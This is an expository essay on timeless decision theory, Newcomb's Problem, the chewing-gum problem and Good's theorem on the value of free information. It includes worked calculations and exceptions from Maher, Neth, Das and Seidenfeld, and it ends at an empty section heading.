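# Timeless Decision Theory and the Value of Information

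## Newcomb's Problem and the two rules of choice it divides

Timeless decision theory is a rule for choosing between acts. An agent who follows it treats the choice as determining the output of the agent's reasoning, a computation, wherever that computation runs or someone has predicted its result. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2010) proposed the rule in *Timeless Decision Theory* to replace two older rules, causal and evidential decision theory, whose defenders have argued for decades over Newcomb's Problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

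Decision theory, a field shared by philosophy, economics and statistics, studies which act is best for an agent with given wants and beliefs. Most decision theorists assume that an agent who can get free information before choosing should expect to do at least as well as one who cannot. Yudkowsky argued against the causal rule on the grounds that an agent who follows it would sometimes pay not to learn a truth. His objection depends on how the causal rule handles probability, which is the only point on which it differs from the evidential rule.

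### Expected utility and the two boxes

Both older rules use expected utility. The *utility* of an outcome is a number for how much the agent wants it. The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose, in Yudkowsky's example, that an agent values chocolate ice cream at 10, vanilla at 5 and nothing at 0. A 10% chance of chocolate then has an expected utility of 1 and a 30% chance of vanilla has 1.5, so the agent would swap the chance of chocolate for the chance of vanilla. An expected utility maximiser picks an act with the highest expected utility.

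The arithmetic does not settle which probability an outcome should get while the agent is still deciding. In most choices, every sensible way of assigning it gives the same result. The physicist William Newcomb devised a case in which they give different results, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to his colleagues in 1969.

In Yudkowsky's telling, a superintelligent being called the Predictor comes to Earth and sets two boxes in front of you. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take box B alone or both boxes. The Predictor put the million in box B if it forecast that you would take only that box, and left it empty if it forecast that you would take both. It has since moved on to its next game, and you can no longer change what is in the boxes. You have watched it play a thousand rounds with people like you, some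 of whom took one box and some both, and its forecast was right every time.

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxers reason that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether box B is full or empty. Since the choice cannot affect what is in box B, they conclude by the dominance principle that taking both is better. Yudkowsky sharpens the argument by imagining that box B has no back, so a friend standing behind it can already see whether the million is there.

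One-boxers point out that only two of the four possible outcomes have ever occurred. Everyone who took box B alone left with a million dollars, and everyone who took both boxes left with a thousand. Causal theorists usually reply that the Predictor has chosen to pay people for being irrational, much as another being might pay people for believing that the sky is green.

### Observing an act and setting it

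Evidential decision theory is the rule that ranks acts by how good the outcome is expected to be, given the news that the act is done. Its formula is

EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | a)

where the sum runs over outcomes x, and p(x | a) is the ordinary conditional probability: the probability of x and a together, divided by the probability of a. Yudkowsky supposes that half of all past players took one box and half took both, and that the Predictor never erred. One-boxing and a full box then occurred together in 50% of rounds, and one-boxing occurred in 50% of rounds, so the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 1. The probability of a full box given two-boxing is 0. Counting each dollar as one unit of utility, one box is worth 1,000,000 and both boxes are worth 1,000.

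The result holds even if the Predictor is imperfect. If the forecast is right with probability r for either choice, taking one box has an expected value of $1,000,000r, and taking both has an expected value of $1,000,000(1 − r) + $1,000. Taking one box has the higher expected value when r exceeds 0.5005. At 90% accuracy, the expected values are $900,000 for one box and $101,000 for both.

Causal decision theory is the rule that ranks acts by what they would bring about, holding fixed whatever they cannot physically affect. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, puts it as choosing acts that "causally promote desirable outcomes", even when doing them indicates bad outcomes that they do not cause. Yudkowsky writes the causal rule with the same formula as the evidential one and changes only the probability:

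EU(a) = Σ u(x) · p(x | do a)

The meaning of "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who draws causes as arrows between variables. Yudkowsky explains the method with a sidewalk. The season affects how likely it is to rain and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. Anyone who accepts this diagram can work out the probability of a complete state of affairs by multiplying one factor for each variable, and each factor depends only on the variables whose arrows lead into it:

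p(season) · p(rain | season) · p(sprinkler | season) · p(wet | rain, sprinkler) · p(slippery | wet)

Yudkowsky's figures for a summer day with no rain, the sprinkler on, and a wet, slippery sidewalk are 25%, 80%, 30%, 99% and 80%, which multiply to a little under 5%.

Someone who looks out of the window and sees a wet sidewalk can rightly conclude that it has probably rained. Someone who empties a bucket of water over the sidewalk learns nothing about the rain. Pearl represents emptying the bucket as an *intervention*, which sets a variable by hand and cuts the arrows that lead into it. In the product above, the factor for wetness drops out and wetness takes the value that the person gave it. Season, rain and sprinkler keep their earlier probabilities, and only the probability of slipperiness changes. So p(rain | wet) is higher than p(rain), while p(rain | do wet) equals p(rain).

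An experimenter can test the direction of causation. Pouring water on the sidewalk brings no rain, so wet sidewalks do not cause rain. Seeding the clouds does wet the sidewalk, which rules out a hidden third factor causing both while rain itself has no effect.

In Yudkowsky's diagram of Newcomb's Problem, the agent's state of mind at 7 a.m. causes both the Predictor's forecast, which determines the contents of box B, and the agent's choice at 8 a.m. The choice and the contents are therefore correlated. A causal reasoner evaluates an act by cutting the arrow into the choice, so box B has the same probability q of being full whichever act she considers. Taking only box B is worth an expected $1,000,000q, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. She therefore takes both, because that is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of q.

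In Yudkowsky's worked example, q is zero because the agent is a causal reasoner and the Predictor saw this at 7 a.m. She therefore compares $0 for one box with $1,000 for both. An agent who took q from the overall record would set it at one half and compare $500,000 with $501,000. She would still take both boxes but would greatly overestimate her winnings, since everyone who takes both gets $1,000. Yudkowsky (2009) identified this false forecast as a defect in the standard way of cutting arrows, separate from the complaint that two-boxers end up poorer, in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a forum post that preceded the paper.

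### The chewing-gum problem

Newcomb's Problem gives a reader who wants the million a reason to adopt the evidential rule, but causal theorists have a counterexample to that rule. Nozick's 1969 paper already contained a version, and philosophers call this type of case Solomon's Problem, after a story about King Solomon that Allan Gibbard and William Harper told in 1978. A common version involves smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky replaced smoking with chewing gum because smoking does cause cancer, and people find it hard to reason from a premise they know to be false.

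In his version, researchers report that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of 50, against 10% of people who do not. A second study then finds that most gum-chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and gives these death rates:

| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Gene present | 89% die | 99% die |
| Gene absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Gum helps in both rows. It kills the bacteria that form the abscesses, as a test-tube experiment confirms. Chewers die more often because the gene both causes abscesses and makes people want to chew.

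The figures in Yudkowsky's two studies are not quite consistent. Chewers die at a rate of 89% with the gene and 8% without it, which cannot average to 90%, and the non-chewers' rates of 99% and 11% cannot average to 10%. The argument needs only that carriers of the gene chew much more often than others, so the figures are easy to repair. Suppose that half the population chews, and that 90% of chewers and 10% of non-chewers carry the gene. An evidential reasoner who considers chewing first raises the probability of having the gene to 90%, and gets a risk of death of 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%. A causal reasoner cuts the arrow from the gene to chewing and leaves the probability of having the gene at its rate in the population, 50%.

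| Risk of death | If you chew | If you don't |
|---|---|---|
| Evidential calculation | 80.9% | 19.8% |
| Causal calculation | 48.5% | 55% |

The evidential reasoner therefore refuses the gum. Refusing gives her only evidence that she lacks the gene. It cannot change whether she was born with it, and she gives up a protection that works for carriers and non-carriers alike.

Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, makes the same point with *Toxoplasma*, a parasite that cats carry. Suppose that infection makes people fond of cats but also harms their health, and that the harm, B, is much larger than the small pleasure of adoring cats, s. A causal reasoner always adores cats, because the infection is already present or absent. An evidential reasoner does so only if s/B is greater than the difference in the probability of harm between people who adore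 cats and people who don't. The size of this threshold matters less to Altair than its existence.

The philosopher Ellery Eells published a defense of the evidential rule in 1984. An agent with the gene will feel an urge to chew. Once she notices this urge (the "tickle"), she already knows about the gene, and chewing tells her nothing more about it. The only remaining consideration is that gum protects the throat, so she chews. For agents who cannot detect their own urges, Eells added a step in which the agent treats her tentative decision as evidence and reconsiders repeatedly until the decision settles. Yudkowsky objects that nothing guarantees it will settle. Eells also thought the same procedure would lead an evidential reasoner to take both boxes, which is a larger problem for anyone who wants the million.

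### A rule for the boxes and the gum

Yudkowsky wanted one rule under which an agent takes only box B and also chews the gum. Many philosophers would have called that combination confused. Gibbard and Harper held that Newcomb's Problem and the gum problem have the same structure, and Nozick had challenged one-boxers to name a difference that would justify following dominance in one case and ignoring it in the other.

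Yudkowsky's first answer concerns *precommitment*, which means binding oneself in advance to a later choice. If a causal reasoner can bind herself before the Predictor examines her, she will commit to taking only box B, since by her own standards the commitment causes the Predictor to fill it. If she learns a week ahead that someone will offer her gum, she has no reason to commit to refusing it. Even a causal reasoner can therefore recognise a difference between the two problems. It does not yet follow that she should take only box B when she has made no such commitment and the Predictor has already left.

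A participant in *Open Thread September, Part 3*, a discussion LucasSloan opened on the web forum Less Wrong in September 2010, suggested a quicker test. You would be glad if someone forced you to chew gum, but angry at missing the million if someone forced you to take both boxes. The test works only if the Predictor foresaw that you would be forced. If a stranger surprised both you and the Predictor by pushing box A into your arms, you would be $1,000 richer. Newcomb's Problem depends on the link between your way of deciding and the forecast, and the gum problem has no such link.

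Nozick suggested in 1993 that people weigh evidential and causal utilities together. With a million dollars on the evidential side and a thousand on the causal side, almost any weighting favours taking one box, while the stakes in the usual gum-like cases are close enough for the causal side to prevail. Yudkowsky looked for a single principle instead. Three friends of his who took one box also gave the causal answer to a gum-like problem with a million dollars on the evidential side, where a mixture should have favoured the evidential answer. This is weak evidence about how people reason, as he admits, but it shows that the pattern he sought has some appeal to people with no theory to defend.

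In 2009 Yudkowsky described cases he could not resolve in a forum post, *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*. Wei Dai (2009) then sketched an alternative in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, explaining that there seemed "little hope" of Yudkowsky publishing soon. Yudkowsky responded with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a list of starting ideas from which a well-read reader could rebuild the theory, and said that a proper account would need a small book. The Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published the long manuscript in 2010. Early readers on the forum praised the explanations but complained about the length. One skimmed most of the 111 pages looking for a formal statement of the procedure and found that the text broke off before giving one. By June 2011 a tidier copy with full references had replaced it.

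*Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the shortest statement of the theory: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". The agent also chooses as though controlling the output of every other copy or simulation of that computation. Yudkowsky keeps Pearl's diagrams and the cutting of arrows, but he adds a variable for the unknown output of the agent's computation and intervenes on that variable instead of on the physical act. The Predictor's forecast depends on that output, so an agent who chooses one box also determines the forecast. Whether the agent has the gene does not depend on that output, so the agent can chew the gum.

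## When free information cannot hurt a decision-maker

Yudkowsky's complaint that a causal reasoner would sometimes pay not to learn a truth gets its force from a theorem. In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof that an agent who maximises expected utility never expects to lose by looking at free evidence before choosing. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reports that Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in two manuscript pages in the 1920s, and that Leonard Savage had proved a form of it in his 1954 book on the foundations of statistics.

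### What a forecast is worth

The *value of information* is the expected utility of choosing after learning something minus the expected utility of choosing without learning it. Information is free in Good's sense if getting it costs nothing and doesn't change the agent's available acts or their payoffs.

Suppose bet A pays 100 if it rains tomorrow, bet B pays 60 if it stays dry, and an agent may take only one. She gives rain a probability of 0.4. Bet A is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40 and bet B is worth 0.6 × 60 = 36, so she takes bet A and expects 40. If a perfect forecaster tells her the weather first, she will take bet A when rain is coming and bet B when it is not. Before she hears the forecast, she expects 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 60 = 76, so the forecast is worth 76 − 40 = 36.

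Real forecasters make mistakes, so suppose this one is right 80% of the time, whether or not it rains. Each entry in the table is a bet's payoff times the probability that the forecaster makes the given forecast and the bet wins.

| | Forecast: rain | Forecast: dry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Bet B | 7.2 | 28.8 | 36 |

Without the forecast, the agent has to pick a row, and the better row totals 40. With it, she can pick the larger number in each column, which gives her 32 + 28.8 = 60.8, so the forecast is worth 20.8. A forecaster who is right with probability r is worth 76r − 40 to her, as long as r is above about 0.526. If he does only a little better than a coin toss, she will bet on rain whatever he announces, so his forecast is worth nothing.

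### The proof

Write u(a, s) for the utility of act a in state s, and e for a possible result of looking. An agent who chooses now can expect

maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

and an agent who looks before choosing can expect

Σₑ p(e) · maxₐ Σₛ p(s | e) · u(a, s)

Three steps show that looking is at least as good as choosing now.

1. Let a* be the act with the highest expected utility now. After any result e, the agent will pick whichever act is best given e. That act is at least as good, given e, as a*.
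2. Since this is true of every result, it is true on average. The value of looking is therefore at least Σₑ p(e) · Σₛ p(s | e) · u(a*, s), which is what she would expect if she looked and then did a* regardless.
3. For each state s, adding up p(e) · p(s | e) over all the results gives back p(s). The sum in step 2 therefore equals Σₛ p(s) · u(a*, s), which is the value of choosing now.

Looking is strictly better unless a* would still be among the best acts after every result that might occur.

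As Skyrms points out, the two formulas differ only in the order of averaging and maximising. He also draws the theorem as a graph. For the weather bets, the graph shows the expected utility of the better bet against the probability of rain. It falls from 60 at probability 0 to 37.5 at probability 0.375, where the bets tie, and then climbs to 100 at probability 1. A perfect forecast moves the probability to 0 or 1, so the expected utility of betting after the forecast lies on the straight line joining the graph's two ends. At a probability of 0.4, the straight line is at 76 and the graph is at 40. The gap between them is the value of the information, and it can never be negative because the graph never rises above the straight line.

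Good's theorem shows only that an agent cannot expect beforehand to lose on average by listening to a free forecast. An agent who listens still loses on the 8% of days when it rains after a forecast of dry weather, getting nothing instead of the 100 she would otherwise have had.

Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Savage's simpler reason for the result: "the person is free to ignore the observation". An agent who looks can still carry out any plan that was open to her before, including doing a* whatever she sees, so looking only adds to her options. That would be enough if she chose her whole plan in advance, but she chooses after seeing the result, by whatever then seems best to her. The proof therefore has to show that her later choice will match the best plan.

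### What the proof assumes

Each of Good's assumptions does a particular job in that argument.

| Assumption | What it does in the proof |
|---|---|
| The agent has one probability function | Step 3 can average the conditional probabilities and recover the original ones |
| She maximises expected utility, now and later | Step 1 can compare her later choice with a*, and step 2 can average the comparisons |
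| She is certain that she will update by conditioning | Her later probability for s, after result e, is the p(s \| e) of the formula |
| The state does not depend on whether she looks | The same p(s) applies to both formulas |

Conditioning means moving from p(s) to p(s | e) on learning e. Skyrms gives comic examples of what goes wrong without these assumptions. In an Abbott and Costello film, Costello has to keep a match dry. He assures Abbott he knows it is dry because he lit it earlier to check, but lighting it used it up. A prisoner who expects his captor to put a worm in his brain that will make him update on the opposite of whatever he observes has no reason to observe anything. A compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then picks the worst act, has no reason to either.

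The theorem also covers one agent acting alone. Information can hurt a player in a game if the other players know she has it and change their moves.

### More than one probability, or a different rule

Some theorists think that an agent with little evidence should have a set of probability functions rather than a single one. Wheeler works through an example by the statistician Teddy Seidenfeld in which such an agent turns down free information. Her probabilities that Germany will win the next football World Cup range from 0.1 to 0.9. Someone is about to toss a fair coin, and she must either pay €0.50 or accept a bet. She wins €1 if the coin lands heads and Germany wins the Cup, or if it lands tails and Germany doesn't win. Otherwise she loses €1.

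Before the toss, agreement has a probability of exactly one half, whatever Germany's chances are, so the bet is worth zero and she prefers it to paying €0.50. If she sees the coin land heads, agreement requires a German win, so its probability could be anything from 0.1 to 0.9. The range is the same if the coin lands tails. Statisticians call this widening *dilation*. If she judges each act by its lowest expected utility, she now values the bet at −€0.80 and pays the €0.50 instead. She can foresee that she will pay whichever way the coin lands, so seeing it is worth −€0.50 to her.

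Good's theorem still holds for each probability function in her set. If she had a single probability of 0.9 for Germany, she would accept the bet after heads and pay the €0.50 after tails, and seeing the coin would be worth €0.15. The trouble comes from combining the functions, because her worst case is a 0.1 chance for Germany after heads and a 0.9 chance after tails, and no single function in the set gives both.

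Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Seidenfeld asked in 2008 which theories of choice never require or permit an agent to pay to avoid free data. In an answer quoted in Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information*, they said they knew of only one, expected utility theory with a single "countably additive" probability function. This means that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities.

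An example shows why that condition matters. Suppose a stranger has picked two positive whole numbers, and an agent considers every number equally likely. Each number then has a probability of zero, although the stranger certainly picked one. The agent thinks the two picks are equally likely to be the larger, so she values a ticket that pays 100 if the second is larger at 50. If she learns the first number, whatever it is, she will become certain that the second is larger, since infinitely many numbers are larger and only finitely many are not. She would then pay 90 for the same ticket, so she has a reason not to hear the first number. Step 3 of the proof fails because averaging over infinitely many results no longer gives her original probability.

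Other theorists keep a single probability function and change the rule of choice. Under the philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, an agent may give bad outcomes extra weight. In one version, she starts from the worst outcome and adds each improvement, multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. Suppose she can have 60 for certain or a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.5. She values the gamble at 0.25 × 100 = 25 and takes the 60. A free test would, with equal probability, raise the gamble's chance of winning to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. After a good result she would value the gamble at 64 and take it. Before the test, she therefore faces a 40% chance of 100, a 50% chance of 60 and a 10% chance of nothing. She values that prospect at 0.81 × 60 + 0.16 × 40 = 55, which is less than the 60 she can have without the test, so she would decline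 it. An expected utility maximiser would value the same test at 10. According to Neth, Buchak considers aversion to information a serious drawback of the theory.

### Doubts about one's own reasoning

Neth keeps expected utility and a single probability function, but questions whether an agent should be certain that she will update by conditioning. People make well-known errors with probability, such as expecting tails after a fair coin lands heads. An agent who knows this, or has seen her friends do it, should give some probability to making such errors herself. She may still fully intend to condition on what she learns, just as someone can plan to run a 10-kilometre race while admitting that she may not finish.

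In one of Neth's examples, Ann will bet on the second toss of a coin whose bias she does not know. She can refuse to bet, accept a mild bet that wins or loses $1, or accept a reckless bet that wins $2 or loses $10. Either bet can be on heads or on tails. If she has not seen the first toss, she can do no better than zero. If the first toss lands heads, she should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the second. The mild bet on heads is then worth $1/3, while the reckless one is worth −$2. But Ann thinks that, with probability ε, she will make too much of the first toss and accept the reckless bet. Seeing the toss is therefore worth

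(1 − ε) · 1/3 − 2ε

to her, which is negative when ε is above 1/7. Neth supposes that an overconfident Ann would give heads a probability of 0.9. At exactly that figure the mild and reckless bets tie at $0.80, so the example needs her to be slightly more overconfident than that. The rest of the calculation stands.

Even if Ann never makes the mistake, believing that she might gives her a reason to look away. Neth proves that if failures to condition are uncorrelated with which act is in fact best, any positive probability of failing makes free information unwelcome in some choice. Under the same assumption, such doubts can never make information more valuable. This does not mean that people should often refuse to learn things. At ε = 5%, seeing the first toss is still worth about 22 cents to Ann. But it could explain some ordinary habits, such as not checking a stock portfolio every day for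 fear of overreacting to small movements.

Skyrms identified what the theorem needs here, and it is less than conditioning on a definite proposition. The agent's present probability for a claim q, on the supposition that her later probability function will be p*, must equal p*(q):

p(q | p_later = p*) = p*(q)

He calls this condition M. An agent who satisfies it trusts the coming change in her beliefs as learning, even if she cannot put into words what she will observe. Ulysses does not satisfy it. He expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe, but he now thinks they are dangerous even if it does convince him. So he is right to have his crew stop their ears and tie him to the mast.

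### Evidence about the external world

An agent can have reason to avoid true evidence even when she is certain that she will condition on it correctly. This possibility arises from a view many philosophers hold about perception. On this view, when someone sees a red wall, her evidence is that the wall is red, not merely that it looks red. Das shows in *The Value of Biased Information* that this view conflicts with Good's theorem.

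His main example is an agent who is about to look at and smell a wall. She is 99% confident that it is red and made of sandalwood. She gives 0.5% to its being white sandalwood under red light, and 0.5% to its being red but made of ordinary wood with sandalwood perfume on it. If the wall is red sandalwood, she will learn that it is, and her confidence in that will rise to 100%. If it is white sandalwood, she will smell the wood correctly but see the wrong color, so her evidence will be only that the wall is sandalwood. This rules out the perfumed wall and raises her confidence that the wall is red sandalwood to 0.99/0.995, or about 99.5%. If the wall is red but made of ordinary wood, her evidence will be only that it is red, which rules out the white wall and raises her confidence by the same amount.

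Her confidence will therefore rise whatever the truth is, and she knows this before she enters the room. Suppose she must choose between a bet that pays 1 if the wall is red sandalwood and a sure payment of 0.9925. Before looking, she prefers the sure payment because the bet is worth 0.99 to her, but after looking she will certainly prefer the bet. By her present probabilities, looking lowers her expected payoff by 0.0025.

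Step 3 of the proof requires that the possible pieces of evidence divide up the possibilities without overlapping. In this example they overlap, because someone with a white sandalwood wall in front of her cannot rule out that it is red. The loss in the example is tiny, but Das proves that whenever an agent can foresee her confidence in some claim rising whatever happens, there is a choice in which free evidence has a negative value. A defender of Good's principle can reply that evidence is only about how things look and smell, or that conditioning is the wrong way to update here, but either reply gives up something that many philosophers want to keep.

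### Causal reasoners and symptomatic acts

Skyrms extended Good's theorem to causal decision theory. Good's proof uses Savage's version of expected utility, which weighs each state by a probability that does not depend on the act. A causal reasoner does the same when she holds fixed whatever she cannot affect, so the proof also applies to her. When an act in a given state can have different consequences, each with some probability, Skyrms adds two conditions. Getting the information must not change how much the agent values any outcome, and she must learn from it only about which state she is in, not about what an act would lead to in a given state. The proof does not apply to evidential decision theory, in which an act can be evidence about the state.

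Maher (1990), in *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, found an exception for causal reasoners too. He defines a *symptomatic act* as one that is evidence for a state it has no tendency to cause. For example, chewing gum is evidence for the gene CGTA. A causal reasoner ignores this evidence while she decides whether to chew, but once she has chewed, she treats it like any other evidence and uses it in later choices.

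In the gum problem with the repaired figures, half the population has the gene and 90% of chewers do. Suppose a causal reasoner knows that tomorrow she can buy a ticket for 70 that pays 100 if she has the gene. Today she puts the gene at 50%, so she values the ticket at 50. If she chews, she will put the gene at 90% tomorrow and buy the ticket. At today's 50%, she expects that purchase to lose her 20. An observation can lead to the same loss. If carriers of the gene are as prone to open a certain sealed envelope as they are to chew gum, then opening it has a value of −20 to her, even if it contains only a weather report.

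Maher showed that causal decision theory can in this way lead an agent to refuse free information, and even to reject using the theory for her later choices. He also proved that it never leads her to refuse free information if she can control those choices. With that control, the reasoner in the example could open the envelope and leave the ticket alone.

### Fault or feature

Philosophers disagree about what the exceptions show. Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld considered requiring that a good theory of choice never make agents averse to free data. Neth replies that expected utility theory fails this test when agents have reasonable doubts about themselves, and he calls the aversion "a feature and not a bug". For agents with sets of probabilities, Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, prefer theories that permit avoiding free evidence to theories that require avoiding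 it. Ye, in *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making*, proposes replacing Good's principle with one for "resolute" agents, who stick to their plans.

Maher's condition about controlling later choices helps to sort the cases. Seidenfeld's bettor, Ann and the agent in front of the wall could all look safely if they could settle beforehand what to do afterwards, because their losses come from a later choice that they reject in advance. Costello's match is different because it will not light again, whatever the agent resolves to do next. Even when the loss comes from a later choice, refusing to look may be the agent's most sensible option today, as it is for Ann. So when an agent would rather not know something, we still have to ask whether her way of deciding is at fault or whether anyone in her situation would be worse off knowing.

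## A case in which a causal reasoner pays not to be told

Yudkowsky described a situation in which a causal reasoner does badly if she learns a certain fact, while a timeless reasoner loses nothing by learning it. It is Newcomb's Problem with an uncertain order of moves. In 90% of rounds the Predictor moves first, as in the original problem, and fills box B or leaves it empty according to its forecast. In the other 10% it waits until the agent has chosen, then puts the million in box B only if she has taken that box alone. She knows these odds but not which kind of round she is in.

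A friend offers to tell a causal reasoner truthfully whether the Predictor will move first or second, and makes the offer before the Predictor would move if it goes first. Yudkowsky argues that she has to refuse, and should even pay not to be told. He gives the payoffs and the odds but no expected values, so those below are calculated from his figures.

### The price of being told

Suppose she refuses. When she comes to choose, there is a 10% chance that the Predictor is still waiting, in which case her choice will cause box B to be full or empty. Let b be the probability that box B is full if the Predictor has already moved. She cannot affect that, so as a causal reasoner she uses the same b for both acts:

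One box: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + 0.9 × b × $1,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.9 × b × $1,000,000

Taking one box is better by $99,000 whatever b is, so she takes one box. A Predictor that moves first will have foreseen this and filled the box, and a Predictor that moves second will fill it when it sees her choice, so she gets $1,000,000 in every round.

Now suppose she listens. If she hears that the Predictor will move second, she will take one box and get $1,000,000. But nine times out of ten she will hear that it moves first. She then faces the ordinary Newcomb's Problem and will take both boxes. The Predictor foresees that too and leaves box B empty, so she gets $1,000. Before her friend speaks, she can therefore expect

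0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,000,000 = $100,900

from listening, against $1,000,000 from refusing. The news is worth −$899,100 to her, and she would pay any smaller sum to avoid it.

The news has negative value whenever the probability q that the Predictor moves second is between 0.001 and 1, not only when it is 10%. A causal reasoner who has not heard the news gives up $1,000 by leaving box A and gains an expected q × $1,000,000. If q is above 0.001, she takes one box, and the news is worth −(1 − q) × $999,000. If q is below 0.001, she takes both boxes unless she hears that the Predictor will move second, and the news is worth q × $999,000.

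| Chance that the Predictor moves second | Expected if she refuses the news | Expected if she listens | Value of the news |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | $1,000 | $1,499.50 | +$499.50 |
| 0.2% | $1,000,000 | $2,998 | −$997,002 |
| 10% | $1,000,000 | $100,900 | −$899,100 |
| 50% | $1,000,000 | $500,500 | −$499,500 |
| 90% | $1,000,000 | $900,100 | −$99,900 |

A one in five hundred chance that the Predictor moves second is enough to make a causal reasoner take one box and leave with a million dollars. Her friend will almost certainly tell her what she already expects, that the Predictor moved first. She will then take both boxes and lose nearly all of the million.

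Yudkowsky retells a puzzle that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2001, in which the order of moves is also uncertain. The Predictor moves first about half the time, so a causal reasoner who knew nothing more would take one box. But a second being, the Meta-Predictor, which has always been right about both her and the Predictor, announces that either she will take both boxes and the Predictor will move afterwards, or she will take only box B and the Predictor has already moved. If she plans to take both boxes, the contents of box B still depend on her choice, so she should take only box B. But if she plans to take only box B, its contents are already settled, so she should take both. She had a clear answer before the announcement, and now she can't settle on either choice. An evidential reasoner takes only box B and gets the million.

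### The same news a little later

Suppose instead that the friend makes the offer after the time for an early move has passed, but before the agent chooses. If the agent declines, she takes one box as before. If she accepts, there is a 90% chance that she will hear that the Predictor has moved, in which case she will take both boxes and get $1,000 on top of whatever is in box B. In the other 10% of cases, she takes one box, as she would have without the news. By her calculation, listening is worth 0.9 × $1,000 = $900, whatever the value of b.

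The early news would also have let her collect the $1,000 in box A in 90% of rounds, a benefit worth $900. But it would have led the Predictor to leave box B empty in those same rounds, at an expected cost of $900,000, for a net loss of $899,100. When the Predictor moves early, nothing she hears afterward can change what it did, so she counts only the $900 gain.

Paying early not to be told helps the causal reasoner only if she cannot get the answer later. If the friend is still there after the Predictor's early move, she will want the answer she refused earlier. A reliable Predictor will foresee that she will ask, hear that it moved first and take both boxes, so it will leave box B empty. Causal reasoners who can get the answer late will therefore average $100,900, the same as those who listen early. They will still be right, by their own rule, that asking late did not cause the loss.

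A timeless agent takes one box whether she hears that the Predictor moves first, hears that it moves second, or hears nothing. If she hears that it moves first, her reason is the same as in the original problem, and it holds whether the forecast is in the future or the past. If she hears that it moves second, taking one box is plainly better.

| Value of the friend's news | To a causal reasoner | To a timeless reasoner |
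|---|---|---|
| Offered before an early move | −$899,100 | $0 |
| Offered after an early move | +$900 | $0 |

The late offer's value of zero assumes that the Predictor foresaw the offer. If the Predictor did not foresee the friend's visit, its forecast would depend only on what the agent does when nobody tells her anything. A timeless agent who heard that the Predictor had already moved could then take both boxes and get $1,001,000. The late news would be worth $900 to her too, but the Predictor's record would no longer be perfect.

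### Whether the news is free

Yudkowsky offers the case as a last appeal to readers who are content with causal decision theory and unpersuaded by his other arguments. The appeal has the following steps.

1. A causal reasoner who hears that the Predictor moves first will take both boxes and get $1,000. If she hears nothing, she will take one box and get $1,000,000.
2. She knows this before her friend speaks.
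3. By her own rule, she should therefore refuse the news, and pay for silence if she has to.
4. The news is true and relevant to her choice, and her friend asks nothing for it.
5. If people who follow a theory of choice would pay to avoid news like this, that counts against the theory.

Yudkowsky calls such a willingness to pay "a terrible sign regarding the choiceworthiness of a decision theory". This is a weaker claim than a refutation, and the argument depends on the principle that a sound theory never gives an agent reason to avoid free information.

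The arithmetic supports the first three steps as long as the agent cannot settle her later choice in advance. If she could, she would resolve to take one box whatever she heard, and she would lose nothing by hearing the news. This agrees with Maher's *Symptomatic acts and the value of evidence in causal decision theory*, which shows that causal reasoners who control their future choices never refuse free observations. For an agent without that control, the friend's silence substitutes for precommitment, and she would pay as much for a device that held her to one box as for the silence.

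A causal theorist can accept all of this and deny that the news is free. The friend's early offer breaks the assumption, which Skyrms made explicit in Good's proof, that looking does not affect the state, because the contents of box B depend on whether she listens. On this view, the news itself is worth $900, as Good's theorem would suggest, but hearing it costs $900,000. Wheeler describes this as the usual defense of Good's principle, in which an apparent exception hides a cost of learning that the agent should weigh against the benefit. Similarly, if a rich uncle promised $900,000 to any niece who left a certain letter sealed, a niece who did so would not discredit her theory of choice.

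Yudkowsky answers that the $900,000 loss comes from how the agent will choose, not from the news itself. The uncle pays for an unopened letter, whatever the niece would have done after reading it, whereas the Predictor fills box B for anyone it expects to take only that box, whether or not she has heard the news. An agent who listens and still takes one box therefore gets her million. Listening costs $900,000 only for someone who will take both boxes when she hears that the Predictor moves first.

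That answer is a good reply to the comparison with the letter. It also distinguishes the causal reasoner from Neth's Ann, who looks away from the coin because she fears making a mistake. The causal reasoner pays not to be told even though she expects that, once told, she would understand her choice better and apply her own theory to it correctly.

The causal theorist can still reply that, by the dominance principle, taking both boxes is no mistake once an early Predictor has moved. She already says that the Predictor pays people for being irrational in the original problem, and she can add that it penalizes rational people for hearing the news in this one. On this view, paying the friend to keep quiet is a sensible response to an unusual environment.

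### Dynamic inconsistency and a half-remembered paper

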